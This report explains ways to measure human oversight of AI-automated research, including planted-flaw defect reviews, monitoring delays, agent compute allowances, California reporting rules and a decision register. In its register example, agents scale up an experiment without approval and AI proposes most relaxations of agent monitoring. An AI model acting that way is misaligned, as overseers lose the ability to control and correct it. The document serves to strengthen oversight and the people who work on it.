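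Defect reviews measure whether people's reviews of AI outputs work. For a random sample of outputs, such as code changes, data analyses and logs of training runs, the company records what kind of review a person carried out and how much AI helped with it. It also records any defects, their severity and when somebody found them. Chan and colleagues expect this to take more effort than their other measures of oversight. Many outputs are part human and part AI, so the company needs a way to label who wrote what. Engineers can usually agree on what counts as a bug, but researchers may disagree for years about whether an analysis is flawed. Companies could also define "review" differently, with one counting a quick glance and another requiring a full audit.

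A falling defect rate can mean that the work has improved or that people are finding fewer of the defects, and planted flaws help to tell these apart:

estimated defects = defects found ÷ share of planted flaws found

Suppose that in each of two years, 1,000 code changes contain 50 serious defects. In the first year, checks find 40 of the defects and 80% of the planted flaws. In the second, they find only 25 of the defects and 50% of the planted flaws. The reported defect rate falls from 4% to 2.5%, although the actual rate hasn't changed. Dividing the number of defects found by the share of planted flaws found gives 50 in both years (40 ÷ 0.8 and 25 ÷ 0.5). This works only if the planted flaws are about as hard to find as the real ones, which is another reason to have outsiders write them.

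Even a flaw that is caught can do damage before it is fixed. Pistillo and colleagues therefore propose reporting the total of three delays: from an agent's action to the monitor's flag, from the flag to a person's review, and from the review to the remedy. In an incident that OpenAI disclosed in September 2026, the monitor flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes, a person began reviewing it three minutes later, and the company stopped the run 150 minutes after that. The total delay was up to 168 minutes, but OpenAI could have accurately reported 18 minutes if it had counted only the time to the first review.

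Review delays grow when many flags arrive at once. Anthropic's safety staff read about 50 transcripts a week, so an incident that produced 5,000 flags would take them 100 weeks to review. Pistillo and colleagues accept that reviewers could work faster in an emergency, but even at ten times the pace, the review would take ten weeks. A government could therefore use a lengthening delay as a signal to step in.

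Companies should separately report the flags that AI resolves without a person. Suppose people used to resolve every flag, taking 200 minutes on average, and the company now lets AI resolve 90 out of 100 in one minute each. If people still average 200 minutes on the other 10, the overall average drops to about 21 minutes. Part of that drop may be a real improvement, but people work no faster than before and now see only a tenth of the flags.

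### What agents can do between approvals

Agents do most of their work between the decisions that people approve. Pistillo and colleagues suggest two measures of how much agents direct their own work during that time. One is the automation level of each category of task, with a flag for any line of research in which AI leads every task. The other is what agents can access without asking anyone, especially the computing power they can use for experiments they choose themselves.

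A line of research is flagged only if AI leads every task in it, so a trivial change can remove the flag. In the laboratory with 20 lines of research and 20 tasks in each, AI led every task in five lines and 26% of tasks overall. If a person takes over formatting the charts in each of those five lines, the number of flags falls from five to zero, but the share of AI-led tasks falls only to 25%. Reporting how many tasks people lead in each line, and whether those tasks include choosing the question, would avoid this problem.

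Computing power is a useful unit because it limits how much agents can do with their freedom. Overseers should total it across each group of agents that can work together. An allowance of 50 GPU-hours a day (a GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for an hour) is modest for a single agent, but 200 agents that can coordinate would have 10,000 GPU-hours a day between them, enough to keep more than 400 processors running around the clock.

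In October 2026, the research organisation RAND published *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, by Gopal Sarma, Rachel Steratore and two colleagues. According to Pistillo and colleagues, it treats an agent's autonomy level as one factor in how much oversight the agent needs. They also cite it to support tracking agents' access to computing power, training runs and evaluations. An agent that leads its tasks on a small budget might then need less oversight than a more closely directed one that can alter a training run. In Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026), Steratore argued that governments should prepare for such systems now.

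California may make some of this reporting compulsory. Pistillo and colleagues write that in November 2026 the state's Government Operations Agency recommended requiring companies to report automation levels. The Governor of California's announcement, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), doesn't mention the levels specifically. It presents transparency about automated AI research as part of a package with compulsory independent oversight, emergency shutdown orders and a power to cap recursive self-improvement.

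Anthropic publishes automation levels only as company-wide shares. OpenAI uses the same list of tasks to report success rates but gives no levels. If California required levels for each category on that list, an overseer could compare the two companies directly. But the levels would still not show who approves a training run, and a task would be rated "leads" instead of "autonomous" even if a person approved everything without reading it. California would also need to require some measure of decisions.

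A bill that followed in December would require leading developers to publish monthly reports on how much computing power they use for safety work and how much for advancing capabilities, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026). Independent evaluators would verify the reports. The state's emergency services office would cap the share of computing power used for recursive self-improvement and review the cap every quarter. The cap would give companies a reason to count borderline work as safety research, so how the bill defines each category would matter as much as the percentages.

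*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes records that could support such reports. Each company would log all its GPU-hours in a database, with the type of work and details such as the user, the model and the data. Dean and Larsen estimate that thorough auditing could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies were under strong pressure to cheat. In their two sample disclosures, capabilities research takes 66% of computing power without a slowdown and 20% with one. A 6% error could not hide a change that large, though it could easily hide a small shift from one month to the next. The database also wouldn't record who chose each experiment unless companies added a field for it.

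### Who checks the figures

Almost all these measures would come from the companies themselves, which have reasons to make the results look good. Chan and colleagues note that a company might understate its automation for fear of government intervention. They recommend that outside organisations corroborate the results or run the surveys themselves with a standard method.

Under SB 53, California's existing law on frontier AI, companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and public bodies can verify what they report. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) traces this approach to an earlier state report on AI policy. The November proposals would go further and put independent monitors in the laboratories, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Anthropic has said the outside evaluators it plans to host will have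 access comparable to that of its own risk assessors.

Voluntary access has limits. Pistillo and colleagues point out that METR's assessment of Anthropic was meant to verify how much computing power went to safety, but that this check was dropped partway through. An evaluator with a legal right to the records would have a stronger position. The evaluator could also see trade secrets that the company would never publish, which removes much of the reason for withholding the figures from everyone.

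### One quarter in a decision register

A register combines the proposals by listing each reserved decision, who proposed it and who approved it. An AI laboratory that made 40 reserved decisions in a quarter would have 40 entries for that quarter.

| Decision | Number | AI proposed | Person proposed | Person approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start a large training run | 6 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Scale up an experiment | 18 | 15 | 3 | 17 |
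| Use a new model inside the company | 5 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Release a model | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Relax the monitoring of agents | 8 | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| Total | 40 | 26 | 14 | 39 |

AI proposed 65% of the decisions, and people approved all but one. The exception was an experiment that agents scaled up without approval. Pistillo and colleagues want every such case described. A description is more useful here than reporting that 2.5% of decisions were unapproved, because an evaluator would want to know how large the experiment was, why nobody stopped it and whether it could happen again.

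Unlike the total, the breakdown also shows that AI made no proposals to release a model but made six of the eight proposals to relax the monitoring of agents. All six may have been sensible, for instance because a monitor kept flagging harmless work, but an overseer would probably want to read those six files first.

Outside evaluators also planted 12 flawed proposals during the quarter, and approvers caught nine, or 75%. With so few tests, chance has a large effect. Wilson's method, which suits small samples, gives a range for the true catch rate. Here p is the observed rate, n is the number of flaws and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval:

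centre = (p + z² ÷ 2n) ÷ (1 + z² ÷ n)

margin = z × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n + z² ÷ 4n²) ÷ (1 + z² ÷ n)

With p = 0.75 and n = 12, the centre is 0.69 and the margin is 0.22, so the interval runs from about 47% to 91%. The approvers could be missing anywhere from about a tenth of the flaws to just over half.

One quarter therefore can't show a trend, and even two quarters would rarely be enough. If approvers caught six out of 12 in the next quarter, the rate would fall from 75% to 50%, but a difference at least that large would arise about 40% of the time if nothing had changed. The count would have to fall to three out of 12 before a standard test found the drop significant at the 5% level. If approvers kept catching 75% for a year, they would have caught 36 out of 48, and the interval would narrow to between 61% and 85%.

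More tests would help, but the laboratory makes too few reserved decisions to conceal them. It would need about 150 planted flaws in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 75% to 60%. It could plant that many among code changes, which people approve every day, and use the reserved decisions for a yearly figure. The three misses are also worth studying individually. If all three were proposals to relax monitoring, the laboratory should act without waiting for a larger sample.

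If each entry in the register takes 15 minutes, 40 entries take ten hours. Most of the work is in writing convincing flaws, which requires someone who understands the research. If each flaw takes two days, writing 12 a quarter would take 24 working days. That is a small expense for a company that can afford large training runs, but a university laboratory might test its approvers only once a year.

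The easiest way to make the register look better is to remove decisions from it. Suppose the laboratory decides that scaling up an experiment no longer needs a person's approval and removes it from the register. In the next quarter, people approve all 22 of the remaining decisions, so their share rises from 97.5% to 100%, although AI now makes 18 decisions that people used to make. Under the old list, people would have approved 22 of 40 decisions, or 55%. The laboratory should keep removed entries in the register for at least a year, for the same reason that an insurer should keep using its old task list alongside a new one.

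### Keeping task and decision measures together

A register of 40 decisions leaves out the thousands of small choices that agents make in a quarter. An overseer can use task measures to decide where to look for them. If the category "analyse results" moves from "collaborates" to "leads", agents have probably started to choose which failed runs to exclude and which comparisons to report.

An evaluator could estimate their number by sampling. Suppose agents carry out 1,000 analyses in a quarter. The evaluator picks 50 at random and finds that six contain an unreviewed choice that would have changed the conclusion. At that rate, about 120 of the 1,000 analyses contain one, three times the number of decisions in the register. Because the sample is small, the true number could be anywhere from about 60 to 240, but even 60 is more than the number of decisions in the register.

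People can't approve every choice like this. If they tried, they would have the same problem as the clerk with three seconds for each letter. They can instead set a rule for the choices that recur. If four of the six choices were about excluding failed runs, a research lead could list the only acceptable reasons for excluding one. That rule then goes into the register as a decision with a named owner, and any later change to it is a new entry.

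Decision measures also help to interpret the task ratings. If the person who approves a level 4 task catches 90% of planted flaws, the rating describes the work fairly well. If the approver catches only 10%, the work is close to level 5 in practice. An overseer with only the task ratings could not tell the two cases apart.

A register can't replace the task ratings either, because it changes late. People might keep approving all 40 decisions while AI takes over the experiments, analysis and summaries behind them, and the approvers gradually lose the knowledge they need to disagree. The task ratings would rise during that time, well before anyone changed a rule about who decides. Chan and colleagues describe the opposite problem. If people's only remaining task is choosing the direction of research, handing it to AI would barely change the share of tasks AI does but could greatly speed up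 progress. This would appear in the register as a change in who proposes the next training run.

The two measures are most useful when an overseer can link them. *Technical primer*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), says people still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue. An evaluator could check this for a single training run by starting at its entry in the register and tracing back through the tasks that led to it. If a person chose the question and examined the main results, the final approval rests on some independent knowledge. If AI led every task and also wrote the proposal, the approver's signature is the only human contribution, and the evaluator should plant the next flaw there.
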